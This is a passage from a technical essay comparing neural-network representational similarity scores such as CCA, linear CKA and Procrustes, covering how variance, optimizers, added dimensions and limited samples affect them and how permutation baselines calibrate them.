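where η is the learning rate. In the earlier worked example, X had two uncorrelated neurons with variances 9 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step leaves 10% of the error along the first neuron and 90% of the error along the second. After ten steps the first error is practically zero, while 35% of the second remains. If we triple the activity of the second neuron, both errors shrink equally fast. CCA gives the two versions of X a similarity of 1.

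A rotation leaves the variances along the principal directions unchanged, so the readout learns at the same speed. Kornblith and colleagues credit this analysis to a 1991 paper by LeCun and colleagues. They add that the scale of the inputs can also affect the final solution if training stops early or the model has more weights than it needs. If a network's random starting weights have no preferred direction, rotating the activations doesn't change the distribution of training runs, but an arbitrary linear transformation does. Kornblith and colleagues see the popularity of batch normalization as further evidence that scale matters in training.

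The argument applies to a layer that still has to learn from the representation, but not to a trained network, where the next layer's weights already suit the scale of its inputs.

The argument is also about gradient descent, but developers usually train large models with other optimizers. Adam, one of the most common, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its path depends on the choice of coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that if we rotate the space of weights, stochastic gradient descent follows the same path, rotated, and shows that Adam does not. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that when the data rotate, gradient descent's decision boundaries rotate with them.

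In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), randomly rotating a model's internal coordinates changed the matrix that Adam fitted by about a third of its size, while gradient descent fitted the same matrix up to rounding error. Renumbering the coordinates or flipping their signs made no difference to either optimizer. The starting weights had no preferred direction, so no choice of coordinates could be better for Adam on average. Still, if a similarity score should ignore only the changes that don't affect training, then for models trained with Adam it should ignore little more than renumbering and sign flips, rather than all rotations.

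Muon, a newer optimizer, weakens a different part of the argument. It replaces the gradient of a weight matrix, with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, with approximately UVᵀ, so that every singular direction gets a step of the same size. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites evidence that this doubles the compute efficiency of language-model training relative to AdamW, a variant of Adam. According to *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), Vasudeva and colleagues showed in 2025 that an idealized Muon learns all the principal components of the data at comparable rates, while gradient descent learns the dominant ones first. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (2026) reports that in models that build one matrix as a product of others, gradient descent learns the singular directions one at a time, but under Muon they all grow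 at the same rate after a short initial phase.

Like gradient descent steps, Muon's steps rotate when the gradient rotates and change when we stretch the inputs unevenly. A score that ignores only rotation and overall scale therefore suits both methods equally well. With Muon, however, high variance in the data no longer decides what a network learns first.

### Large directions recur across networks

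Kornblith and colleagues also had evidence from two trained networks of the same design with different random starts. For each network, they plotted the CIFAR-10 test images by the first two principal components of an intermediate layer, the two directions with the most variance. When they colored each image by its position in one network's plot, the colors had much the same arrangement in the other's. In a closer analysis of two such networks, the shared directions were mainly those with the largest variance. In a late layer of 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

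Distances between inputs depend mostly on these large components, so the distances recur too. Kornblith and colleagues argue that the distances are meaningful because other methods use them successfully. Style transfer, for example, repaints a photograph in the style of a painting and measures progress by differences between activations. Cain's experiments don't contradict this, because ordinary training tends to produce similar distances even though a network's output doesn't require one particular set, and a CCA score leaves out this regularity.

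Keeping the size of each direction can also reveal structure within a network. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformers to translate English into German. Each encoder alternated between self-attention and feed-forward sublayers, and each sublayer began by normalizing its input and multiplying every channel by a learned factor. After that multiplication, linear CKA was higher between sublayers of the same kind, producing a checkerboard pattern that was consistent across networks. CCA showed no such pattern, and its scores were the same before and after the multiplication because rescaling channels does not affect it.

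### Three scores that depend on size

Linear CKA, the score that Kornblith and colleagues proposed, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F),

for centred X and Y. The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The numerator adds up the squared inner products between every neuron in X and every neuron in Y.

We can get the same numerator by comparing inputs instead of neurons. The n × n matrix XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of inputs in the first representation, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and summing the results gives ‖YᵀX‖_F². Linear CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between these two matrices, treated as vectors, and it equals 1 when they are proportional.

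Neuroscientists had long compared such tables, usually of distances rather than inner products, using representational similarity analysis (RSA). Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that linear CKA equals the version of RSA that uses squared Euclidean distances, centres both tables and takes the cosine similarity between them. Without centring, the two measures can differ. Williams gives an example with two neurons and three inputs where linear CKA is 0 but RSA without centring is about 1/3, its lowest possible value in that setting.

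The second score, orthogonal Procrustes, rotates or reflects one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other and measures the distance that remains:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖_F over all orthogonal matrices Q.

Schönemann solved this problem in 1966. If XᵀY has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the best choice is Q = VUᵀ, and the squared distance is

d² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*,

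where the nuclear norm ‖A‖_* is the sum of the singular values of A. To ignore overall scale as well, we can use the similarity

‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F),

which lies between 0 and 1. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, point out that the formulas with the nuclear norm also work when X and Y have different widths. The result is the same as if we had added columns of zeros to the narrower one and then rotated. They also showed that this similarity can be computed from XXᵀ and YYᵀ alone, like linear CKA. The two scores can nevertheless differ by a factor of two or three on the same pair of representations.

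The third score, linear-regression R², is the share of the variance in X that a linear prediction from Y explains:

R² = ‖QyᵀX‖_F² / ‖X‖_F²,

where Qy is an orthonormal basis for the columns of Y. It treats the two sides differently. Any invertible linear change to Y leaves the score alone, because the regression can undo it, but stretching X changes how much each of its directions counts. Predicting Y from X generally gives another value. Kornblith and colleagues note a close relation to PWCCA. If we square the inner products in PWCCA's weights, and square the correlations too, the result is exactly R².

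The earlier two-neuron example shows how these scores behave. In X, the first neuron had a variance of 9 and the second had a variance of 1. In Y, the variances were 1 and 4. The two first neurons correlated at 0.8, and the two second neurons at 0.5.

| Score | Original | First neuron of X × 10 | First neuron of X and of Y × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R²_CCA | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| Linear CKA | 0.181 | 0.155 | 0.639 |
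| Procrustes similarity | 0.481 | 0.372 | 0.787 |
| R², predicting X from Y | 0.601 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| R², predicting Y from X | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.625 |

Linear CKA starts low because X varies mostly along its first neuron and Y mostly along its second. Enlarging the first neuron of X alone makes this mismatch worse. When we enlarge the first neuron in both, each representation varies almost entirely along that neuron. The two first neurons correlate at 0.8, so linear CKA comes close to 0.8², or 0.64.

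### Equal weights and variance weights

The singular value decomposition shows exactly how CCA and linear CKA differ. Let u₁, u₂, … be the left singular vectors of X, which SVCCA ranks by variance, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be their squared singular values. Let v₁, v₂, … and μ₁, μ₂, … be the same quantities for Y. The overlap between direction i of X and direction j of Y is their squared correlation, (uᵢᵀvⱼ)².

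The left singular vectors are an orthonormal basis for the columns, so we can use them as Qx and Qy. R²_CCA is then the sum of the squared entries of QyᵀQx, divided by p₁:

R²_CCA = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢᵀvⱼ)² / p₁.

Every overlap has the same weight. For linear CKA, we substitute the two decompositions into YᵀX. The rotations at either end drop out, because they don't affect the Frobenius norm, but the singular values stay:

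CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢᵀvⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²).

Each overlap now has a weight equal to the product of the two directions' variances, so it contributes much only if both variances are large.

Suppose X and Y each have one direction of variance 100 and one of variance 1. If the large directions match perfectly and the small ones are unrelated to anything, R²_CCA is 0.5 and linear CKA is 0.9999. If only the small directions match, R²_CCA is still 0.5, but linear CKA is 0.0001. Kornblith and colleagues object to CCA because it gives both cases the same score. The same numbers can also be used to object to linear CKA, because its value barely depends on whether the small directions match.

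The weights in linear CKA, which is often described as a variance-weighted version of CCA, need not add up to 1, so linear CKA isn't a weighted average. If the neurons in the two-neuron example had matched perfectly but kept their variances, linear CKA would have been only 0.35 and Procrustes similarity 0.71. A low linear CKA can therefore mean that two representations contain different directions, or that they contain the same directions in different proportions. Procrustes similarity is less extreme because it weights matched directions by the product of their standard deviations instead of their variances. With variances of 100 and 1 in both representations, linear CKA gives the first pair of directions 10,000 times the weight of the second, and Procrustes gives it 100 times.

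When all the variances within each representation are equal and the two representations have the same width, linear CKA equals R²_CCA. The choice of optimizer may affect how close the variances are to equal. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) analyzes a simplified model with two groups of directions and finds that Muon balances them better than Adam does, and also better than gradient descent except at the very end of training. If this holds in large networks, the two scores should differ less for models trained with Muon.

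### Why a faint direction may matter

Defenders of linear invariance can reply that variance is a poor measure of importance, since a later layer can amplify a low-variance direction. Experiments have since shown that networks do depend on such directions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks trained to report two features of a string of binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new data, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Representation biases*.

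This imbalance distorted comparisons between networks. Under RSA, a network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. Linear CKA is a form of RSA, so it should be susceptible to the same distortion.

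Lampinen and colleagues traced the imbalance to two main causes. The first is that networks tend to give more variance to the features they learn earlier, and they learn simple features before complex ones. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature before the easy one, the gap narrowed. The second is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, and the resulting representations are not linear transformations of one another. CCA would help with the first cause because it gives low-variance directions the same weight as high-variance ones. It would not help with the second because it matches representations only through linear maps.

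The first cause also explains how both sides can be right about their evidence. If separately trained networks learn features in a similar order, their large directions will be similar, as Kornblith and colleagues observed. The size of a direction then reflects how easily and early the network learned something, but it doesn't measure how much the output depends on that direction.

How much size should count can also depend on what it costs to amplify a faint direction. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derive both scores from this question. They imagine a readout that tries to reproduce a target z, one number per input, and choose its weights w to maximize

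zᵀXw / n − ½ wᵀGw.

One way to compare representations X and Y is to fit a linear readout from each to the same target and measure how well the two readouts agree, averaged over random targets. Each readout maximizes an objective with two terms. The first rewards agreement with the target, and the second is a penalty that depends on a matrix G. If G is the covariance matrix of each representation, the penalty applies to the strength of the readout's output, and the normalized agreement equals R²_CCA for representations of equal width. If G is the identity matrix, the penalty applies to the size of the weights, and the normalized agreement equals linear CKA.

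A readout needs a weight of 10 to turn a direction with standard deviation 0.1 into a signal with standard deviation 1. The first penalty is no larger for this readout than for one that reads a strong direction to the same output level, but the second is 100 times as large as for a direction with standard deviation 1. In a brain, the second penalty can stand for the resources needed to build and maintain strong synapses. Someone who compares representations with CCA therefore assumes that amplification carries no penalty, while someone who uses linear CKA assumes that it carries a large one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the more general point that the transformations a score ignores implicitly define the family of decoders it uses for the comparison.

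### Whitening part of the way

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, show that CCA is equivalent to orthogonal Procrustes applied to whitened data. CCA whitens X and Y, finds the best rotation between them, and measures the fit by the sum of the canonical correlations. Because the two methods differ only in the whitening, we can move gradually from CCA to Procrustes by whitening less.

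Whitening two representations and then fitting a rotation between them is as flexible as CCA on the same components, which is easy to overlook. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared 44 vision and language models by reducing each to its main principal components, whitening them, and fitting one rotation per pair of models. They tested whether the step from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog, points the same way in both models. The average cosine was 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. Only the rotation is rigid, since whitening has already rescaled every retained direction to the same variance, but Shang and colleagues describe the alignment as rigid and take the high agreement as more telling for that reason.

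Ridge CCA makes the amount of whitening adjustable. It looks for weight matrices Wx and Wy that maximize the trace of WxᵀXᵀYWy, subject to

Wxᵀ((1 − α)XᵀX + αI)Wx = I,

and the same constraint for Y. The parameter α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0, the constraint requires the composite neurons XWx to be uncorrelated and of equal length, which gives ordinary CCA. At α = 1, it requires Wx to be orthogonal, which allows only rotations and reflections and gives Procrustes. In between, the method multiplies X by ((1 − α)XᵀX + αI)^(−1/2) before rotating. If the squared activity along a principal direction adds up to λ over all inputs, this changes it to

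λ / ((1 − α)λ + α).

The table shows the result for a large direction and a faint one.

| α | Large direction, λ = 100 | Faint direction, λ = 0.01 | Large ÷ faint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (CCA) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.092 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.020 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 0.011 | 827 |
| 1 (Procrustes) | 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

A little regularization mainly affects the faint direction. At α = 0.1, the large direction is still almost fully whitened, while the faint one has less than a tenth of its fully whitened size. This is useful when the faint directions are mostly noise. Williams and colleagues recommend setting α above 0 because covariance matrices are often singular or nearly singular, which makes full whitening impossible or unstable.

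The effect of α depends on the scale of X. If we multiply all of X by 10, the two values of λ become 10,000 and 1, and at α = 0.5 the ratio after partial whitening falls from 100 to 2. Adding inputs has a similar effect, because λ is a sum over inputs. Unless researchers first bring their representations to a common scale, the same α can produce nearly full whitening in one study and very little in another.

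Williams and colleagues also give a second formula, which adds α times the original data to (1 − α) times the whitened data. The two formulas give the same result at α = 0 and α = 1, but between those values they scale very faint directions differently. For λ = 0.0001 and α = 0.5, ridge CCA gives 0.0002 and the second formula gives about 0.26, so the second formula still amplifies noise that ridge CCA suppresses.

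In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues considered a method of this kind, the canonical ridge, which the economist Hrishikesh Vinod had introduced in 1976 with a separate penalty for each side. They showed that the sum of its squared singular values, suitably normalized, equals R²_CCA with no penalty on either side, approaches regression R² as the penalty on X grows with none on Y, and approaches linear CKA as both penalties grow. The path from CCA therefore ends at linear CKA if one squares the singular values before adding them, and at Procrustes if one does not.

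They nevertheless advised against regularization for exploratory work. Choosing the penalties by cross-validation, which tests how well the fitted maps predict data left out of the fit, takes a lot of computation, and sample size biases the resulting score. They also objected that regularization "makes the meaning of 'similarity' more ambiguous" even as it improves the map, and their aim was to measure similarity, not to map one network onto another.

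This objection is strong when researchers tune α separately for each pair of networks, because a difference between two scores may come from the tuning. It is weaker when they fix α in advance for a whole study. Setting α to 0 or 1 is also a decision about how much variance should count. Reporting the score at several values of α shows whether a conclusion depends on that decision.

### Turning similarities into distances

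Williams and colleagues wanted to compare thousands of networks at once, for instance by sorting them into clusters. Clustering methods often assume that dissimilarities behave like distances on a map. A distance must be zero only for equivalent representations, it must be the same in both directions, and it must satisfy the triangle inequality:

d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y).

If X and Y are both close to Z, they can't be far from each other. Without this property, a cluster built around Z may contain representations that have little in common. Regression R² fails the second requirement, symmetry, because its value depends on which representation one predicts.

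The usual CCA dissimilarity, 1 minus the mean correlation, violates the triangle inequality. Take three representations of one neuron each, where Z correlates at 0.87 with both X and Y, and X and Y correlate at 0.5. The dissimilarity between X and Y is 0.5, almost twice the sum of the other two, which are 0.13 each. If we convert the correlations into angles, we get 60 degrees between X and Y and 30 degrees for each of the other pairs, which satisfies the inequality.

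The same repair works for wider representations. For two representations of equal width,

θ(X, Y) = arccos(mean CCA)

is a true distance. After whitening, each representation is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and θ is the angle between the two points after the best rotation. Angles on a sphere satisfy the triangle inequality. Rotating both representations together doesn't change the angle between them, which is why the inequality survives the search for the best rotation. The argument also covers every partly whitened version of the data, up to and including Procrustes.

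Williams and colleagues checked how often 1 minus the similarity at α = 1 violates the triangle inequality. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of 1,128 pairs violated it with at least one third region. In the first layer of a large collection of image classifiers, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs did. The violations changed how the brain regions were grouped into a tree, and the trees from the two versions were about 85% similar.

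Converting similarity scores to angles never changes which of two pairs is more similar, so it doesn't affect the results of a study that only ranks pairs. It also doesn't support either side of the dispute over variance, because Williams and colleagues show that the arccosine of linear CKA is a true distance too.

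## Does adding dimensions raise the score?

Researchers want a similarity score to depend on what two representations share, not on how many columns they have. CCA compares subspaces, so adding redundant columns, which only repeat or recombine existing activity, does not change the score. Adding columns of noise can affect it, because they create chance correlations whenever the number of inputs is limited.

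A small constructed example lets us add one kind of column at a time. Its numbers follow from the formulas for each score and do not come from a published study. Let a, b, c, d₁, d₂ and d₃ be centred columns of activity, each of length 1 and perpendicular to all the others. Start with

X = [a, b], Y = [a, c].

The two representations share only *a*. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so mean CCA and R²_CCA are both 0.5. Linear CKA, Procrustes similarity, regression R², SVCCA and PWCCA are also 0.5.

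### Copies

Suppose we add three copies of a to each side, so that X = [a, a, a, a, b] and Y = [a, a, a, a, c]. Any composite neuron built from the five columns of X could already be built from a and b. The subspace is therefore the same as before, and the canonical correlations are still 1 and 0. Their average over the rank of X (the number of independent directions, here 2) stays at 0.5, but most of the other scores change.

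| Score | Original | Three copies of a added to both | Three copies of b added to X, of c to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA or R²_CCA, over rank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | 0.5 | 16/17 ≈ 0.94 | 1/17 ≈ 0.06 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Regression R² | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| PWCCA | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Linear CKA compares XXᵀ with YYᵀ. With four columns equal to a, these matrices are 4aaᵀ + bbᵀ and 4aaᵀ + ccᵀ. Their inner product is 4 × 4 = 16, and each has a squared norm of 16 + 1 = 17, so the CKA score is 16/17. Regression from Y now explains four of the five columns of X. PWCCA, with the weights that Morcos and colleagues published, gives the shared direction four times the weight of the other. The copies would not affect the variant that computes weights from each composite neuron's own values, provided the composites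 all have length 1.

The SVCCA score stays the same at first, then jumps to 1. With 98 copies of a added to each side, a accounts for 99 of each side's 100 units of variance, so SVCCA discards b and c.

Four copies of a column a produce the same XXᵀ as a single column equal to 2a, so a score built on inner products treats copying a neuron the same as amplifying it. The disagreement over whether copies should count is therefore the same as the old disagreement over whether size should count. If ten neurons carry a feature instead of one, a readout can use it with smaller weights. Someone who cares about that will want the score to rise, while others will consider the copies mere repetition. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) take the second view in *Contravariance Theory*, where they count exact duplicates once when matching the individual units of two networks.

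Linear CKA can be low for two representations that contain the same features but copy them different numbers of times. Suppose X has m columns equal to a and one equal to b, while Y has one equal to a and m equal to b. Each is an exact linear function of the other, so CCA gives 1. Linear CKA is 2m/(m² + 1), which is 0.47 for m = 4 and 0.02 for m = 100.

Copies leave the mean CCA correlation unchanged only if they are exact. Suppose each side gets one near-copy of a, with a little unrelated noise mixed in. Subtracting a from the near-copy leaves the noise, so each subspace gains a third direction. The canonical correlations become 1, 0 and 0, and their mean drops to 0.33 however faint the noise is. Linear CKA rises to about 0.8, almost the same as with an exact copy.

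### Columns of zeros

Zero columns are common. A unit that never becomes active produces a zero column, and Williams and colleagues suggest adding zero columns, or reducing dimensions with PCA, when two networks differ in width. Zero columns add nothing to XXᵀ, so they don't change linear CKA or Procrustes similarity.

Added columns that are linear combinations of the existing ones don't enlarge the subspace, but they make the covariance matrix singular, and whitening needs its inverse. The usual fix is a pseudo-inverse, which whitens the directions that have some variance and leaves the others at zero. CCA then gives the original correlations of 1 and 0, followed by a zero for each added column.

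The average correlation can be wrong if the sum is divided by the nominal width instead of the rank. With three zero columns on each side, dividing by the rank of 2 gives 0.5, while dividing by the width of 5 gives 0.2. Dividing by the width also gives 0.4 when [a, b, 0, 0, 0] is compared with itself, although the match is perfect. Exact copies of existing columns cause the same error. A researcher who sees CCA fall after adding redundant columns should check the denominator first.

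Adding a little random noise to make the covariance matrix invertible is a worse solution. Whitening scales the noise up to the same variance as everything else, so the harmless zero columns turn into noise columns.

### Faint directions that both representations share

Now add three new directions to the original pair, each with a hundredth of the length of a:

X = [a, b, 0.01d₁, 0.01d₂, 0.01d₃], Y = [a, c, 0.01d₁, 0.01d₂, 0.01d₃].

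The canonical correlations are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so CCA rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Linear CKA, Procrustes similarity and regression R² stay at 0.50 to two decimal places, and PWCCA rises to 0.51. SVCCA stays at 0.5 because it drops the new directions. If the faint directions differ between the two sides instead, CCA falls to 0.2 and the other scores again hardly change. Columns with 0.015% of the total variance can therefore move CCA anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

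More inputs won't change this result, because it isn't due to chance. Four of the five directions match, so anyone who accepts the argument from the next layer should accept 0.8 as the correct score. The risk is that CCA counts faint shared directions fully, whatever they contain. Two networks might both retain a slight trace of an image's overall brightness, for instance, and CCA would give it as much weight as the features they use to recognize objects.

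### Noise when inputs are limited

Adding independent noise columns can only lower the mean correlation when the number of inputs is unlimited, because each column adds a direction that is uncorrelated with the other representation. But when inputs are limited, unrelated columns correlate by chance, and CCA combines these chance correlations into a larger one because it chooses weights to maximize the correlation.

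The size of the effect follows from the geometry. Each centred column has entries that sum to zero, so it lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The columns of Y span p₂ of these. On average, a random direction has a share p₂/(n − 1) of its squared length inside that subspace, just as a random arrow in a room has two thirds of its squared length in the plane of the floor. R²_CCA is the average of this share over the whitened directions of X. For unrelated representations, therefore,

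expected R²_CCA = p₂ / (n − 1), as long as p₂ ≤ n − 1.

This is the null baseline of R²_CCA. It depends on the number of neurons in the wider representation, so comparing ten neurons with 500 gives the same baseline as comparing 500 with 500.

The formula also holds for non-Gaussian data if we make the representations unrelated by shuffling the inputs of one of them. For a centred column q of unit length, the average of qqᵀ over every possible order of the inputs is (I − 11ᵀ/n)/(n − 1), where 1 is a column of ones. This matrix scales every centred vector by the same factor, so the average score over shuffles is exactly p₂/(n − 1) for any data. The same argument gives the same baseline for regression R² when Y predicts X.

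The next table shows what two unrelated representations of equal width would score on 1,001 inputs. The first column of scores comes from the formula above. The mean and largest correlations are large-sample approximations from random matrix theory, and the values for linear CKA assume equal variance in every direction.

| Neurons on each side | R²_CCA | Mean CCA | Largest canonical correlation | Linear CKA |
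|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.64 | close to 1 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Even with ten inputs per neuron, mean CCA between unrelated representations is 0.27, and the best pair of composites correlates at about 0.6. Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA on artificial data with about the same ratio, 2,000 inputs for 200 neurons.

*Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional normal vectors* (2014) explains that when the widths grow in proportion to the sample, the squared correlations of unrelated data spread over an interval between 0 and 1 instead of shrinking to zero. Perfect correlations appear well before either width reaches the number of inputs, because two subspaces must intersect if their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the surrounding space. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) shows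 that the excess equals the number of correlations forced to 1, whatever the true relation. With 1,001 centred inputs and 600 neurons on each side, at least 200 of the correlations are 1. To test whether the largest correlation exceeds chance, researchers can use the fast method for estimating its null distribution in *A Tracy-Widom Empirical Estimator For Valid P-values With High-Dimensional Datasets* (2018).

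We can now add noise to the running example. Let both sides keep the shared column a, and let all the other columns, including b and c, be independent noise. If each side has p columns, the expected score is

R²_CCA = [1 + (p − 1)²/(n − 2)] / p.

The 1 comes from the direction a. The second term is the overlap expected by chance between the remaining p − 1 directions on each side, within the n − 2 dimensions left after removing a.

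| Columns on each side | 2 | 32 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R²_CCA, unlimited inputs | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| R²_CCA, 1,001 inputs | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 1 |

Adding noise columns first lowers the score and then raises it. R²_CCA is 0.50 when one direction in two is shared, and it returns to 0.50 at 500 columns, when only one direction in 500 is shared. A researcher could not tell these two cases apart from the scores alone.

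Linear CKA has a baseline too, and *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that it can report spurious similarity when there are many features per sample. For unrelated data, it is roughly D/(n + D), where

D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

and the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions, here assumed to be the same on both sides. D is an effective number of dimensions. It equals the width if all the variances are equal, but a layer with 1,000 neurons and a few dominant directions might have a D of 10, and with 1,001 inputs its baseline would be about 0.01. Faint noise columns barely change D, whereas CCA counts each one in full. This is a practical advantage of linear CKA in wide networks whose variance is concentrated in a few directions.

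*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) shows that sampling fewer neurons from each system can also make linear CKA misleadingly low. The effect of irrelevant features on model comparison can be hard to predict. In simulations with known answers, *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) added 40 independent, irrelevant features to the original 20. In one condition, the additions made a version of RSA better at model selection, while correlations among the irrelevant features made it much worse.

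Williams and colleagues measured how quickly several distances converge as the number of inputs grows. They compared distances that align representations by renumbering neurons, by rotation, or by any invertible linear transformation, along with a partly whitened version. Distances with more flexible alignments needed more inputs, because those alignments can fit more chance patterns in the data. Flattening a convolutional layer also slowed convergence. A rotation-only distance computed on a flattened layer was still rising at 10,000 images.

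### Why no linearly invariant score works on very wide layers

At a width of 1,000 in the tables above, the CCA score reached 1 and carried no information. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every score that is unchanged by all invertible linear transformations has this problem once a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

Let X and Y be n × p tables of rank n, so p ≥ n, and let Z be any representation. If s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible matrix A, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

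The proof constructs a matrix A that turns X into Y. The n rows of X are independent lists of p numbers. Underneath them, add p − n more rows that span all the directions perpendicular to the first n. The result, X′, is a square matrix with independent rows, so it has an inverse. Build Y′ from Y in the same way and set

A = X′⁻¹Y′.

A is invertible because both its factors are. It also satisfies X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

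Centred tables never meet the condition, because their rows sum to zero, which limits their rank to n − 1. The proof still works for the first n − 1 rows of each table, and the last row follows because it is minus the sum of the others. For centred data, the problem therefore starts at a width of n − 1.

A linearly invariant score would rate X and Y as equally similar to Z even if X came from a trained network and Y were a table of random numbers. With CCA, both scores are 1, because the columns of X span every centred direction, including the whole subspace of Z.

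A convolutional layer with 256 channels at 16 × 16 positions has 65,536 columns when flattened, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that a similarity score could need more examples than the network needed for training. Treating each position as a separate row, or averaging over positions, avoids the problem by leaving only 256 columns.

The theorem does not apply to scores that ignore only rotations and overall scale, but width can still inflate them. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves this for linear CKA, even when the two representations share part of their signal. If the true value is 0.25 and the number of inputs is fixed, the measured value approaches 1 as the width grows.

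### Shuffling the inputs to find the baseline

That 2026 paper, by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, also proposes a correction that works for any score. It estimates the null baseline from the data by breaking the link between the two representations:

1. Compute the score for X and Y.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in X has a random partner, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
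3. Sort all the scores, including the original, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st smallest of 201 scores.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ.

A perfect similarity score stays at 1, and scores typical of unrelated data become 0. The p-value is the share of all scores, including the original, that are at least as high as the original.

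For R²_CCA, the threshold is only slightly above the exact baseline p₂/(n − 1), because the average over many directions varies little from one shuffle to the next. With 1,001 inputs, a raw score of 0.6 between layers of 500 neurons becomes about (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. A raw score of 0.28 between layers of 100 neurons also becomes about (0.28 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.2, so the wider pair's higher raw score is due only to its width.

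Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on unrelated random data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. They found that width affects the raw scores in different ways:

| Score | Behavior on unrelated data as width d grows |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rises with d/n |
| Procrustes similarity | Rises with d/n |
| Mean CCA | Peaks near d = n, then falls in proportion to n/d |
| PWCCA | Approaches its maximum once d exceeds about n |
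| SVCCA | Hardly changes |
| RSA, with rank correlation | Stays near zero |
| Shared nearest neighbors | Stays at k/(n − 1) for k neighbors |

After calibration, all of them stayed at zero, including with heavy-tailed noise.

In the table, mean CCA falls beyond d = n, as one would expect from dividing n − 1 perfect correlations by the nominal width d, the same mistake as with zero columns. Averaged over the rank, mean CCA would stay at 1, so the fall does not mean that very wide layers avoid falsely high scores. SVCCA hardly changed because Gröger and colleagues first reduced each representation to a fixed, small number of directions. With k directions on each side, the baseline of R²_CCA is k/(n − 1), or 0.02 for 20 directions and 1,001 inputs. The original rule of keeping 99% of the variance does not keep the baseline low for noise with equal variance in every direction, since it keeps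 nearly all the directions.

Although calibration can remove false similarity, it can't recover real similarity that the raw score no longer detects. If both layers have at least n − 1 independent directions, CCA gives a score of 1 for the real pairing and for every shuffled pairing. The p-value is then 1 and the formula for the calibrated score becomes 0/0, even if the two networks are identical.

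The guarantee also holds only if the inputs can be exchanged freely. Neighboring frames of a film resemble each other, so shuffling single frames destroys structure within each representation as well as the link between the two. For such data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve this dependence, such as moving whole blocks of inputs.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) object in *Centered Kernel Distance* that shuffling shows what unrelated representations would score but does not remove the bias from sampling only some of the inputs and neurons. They prove that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, meaning a formula that gives the right value on average at every sample size. They recommend the squared distance between the two centred matrices of inner products, which does have one. Their estimator leaves out the terms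 that compare an input or a neuron with itself, because these are always large and push the result up. Its error shrinks as the number of inputs and neurons grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are.

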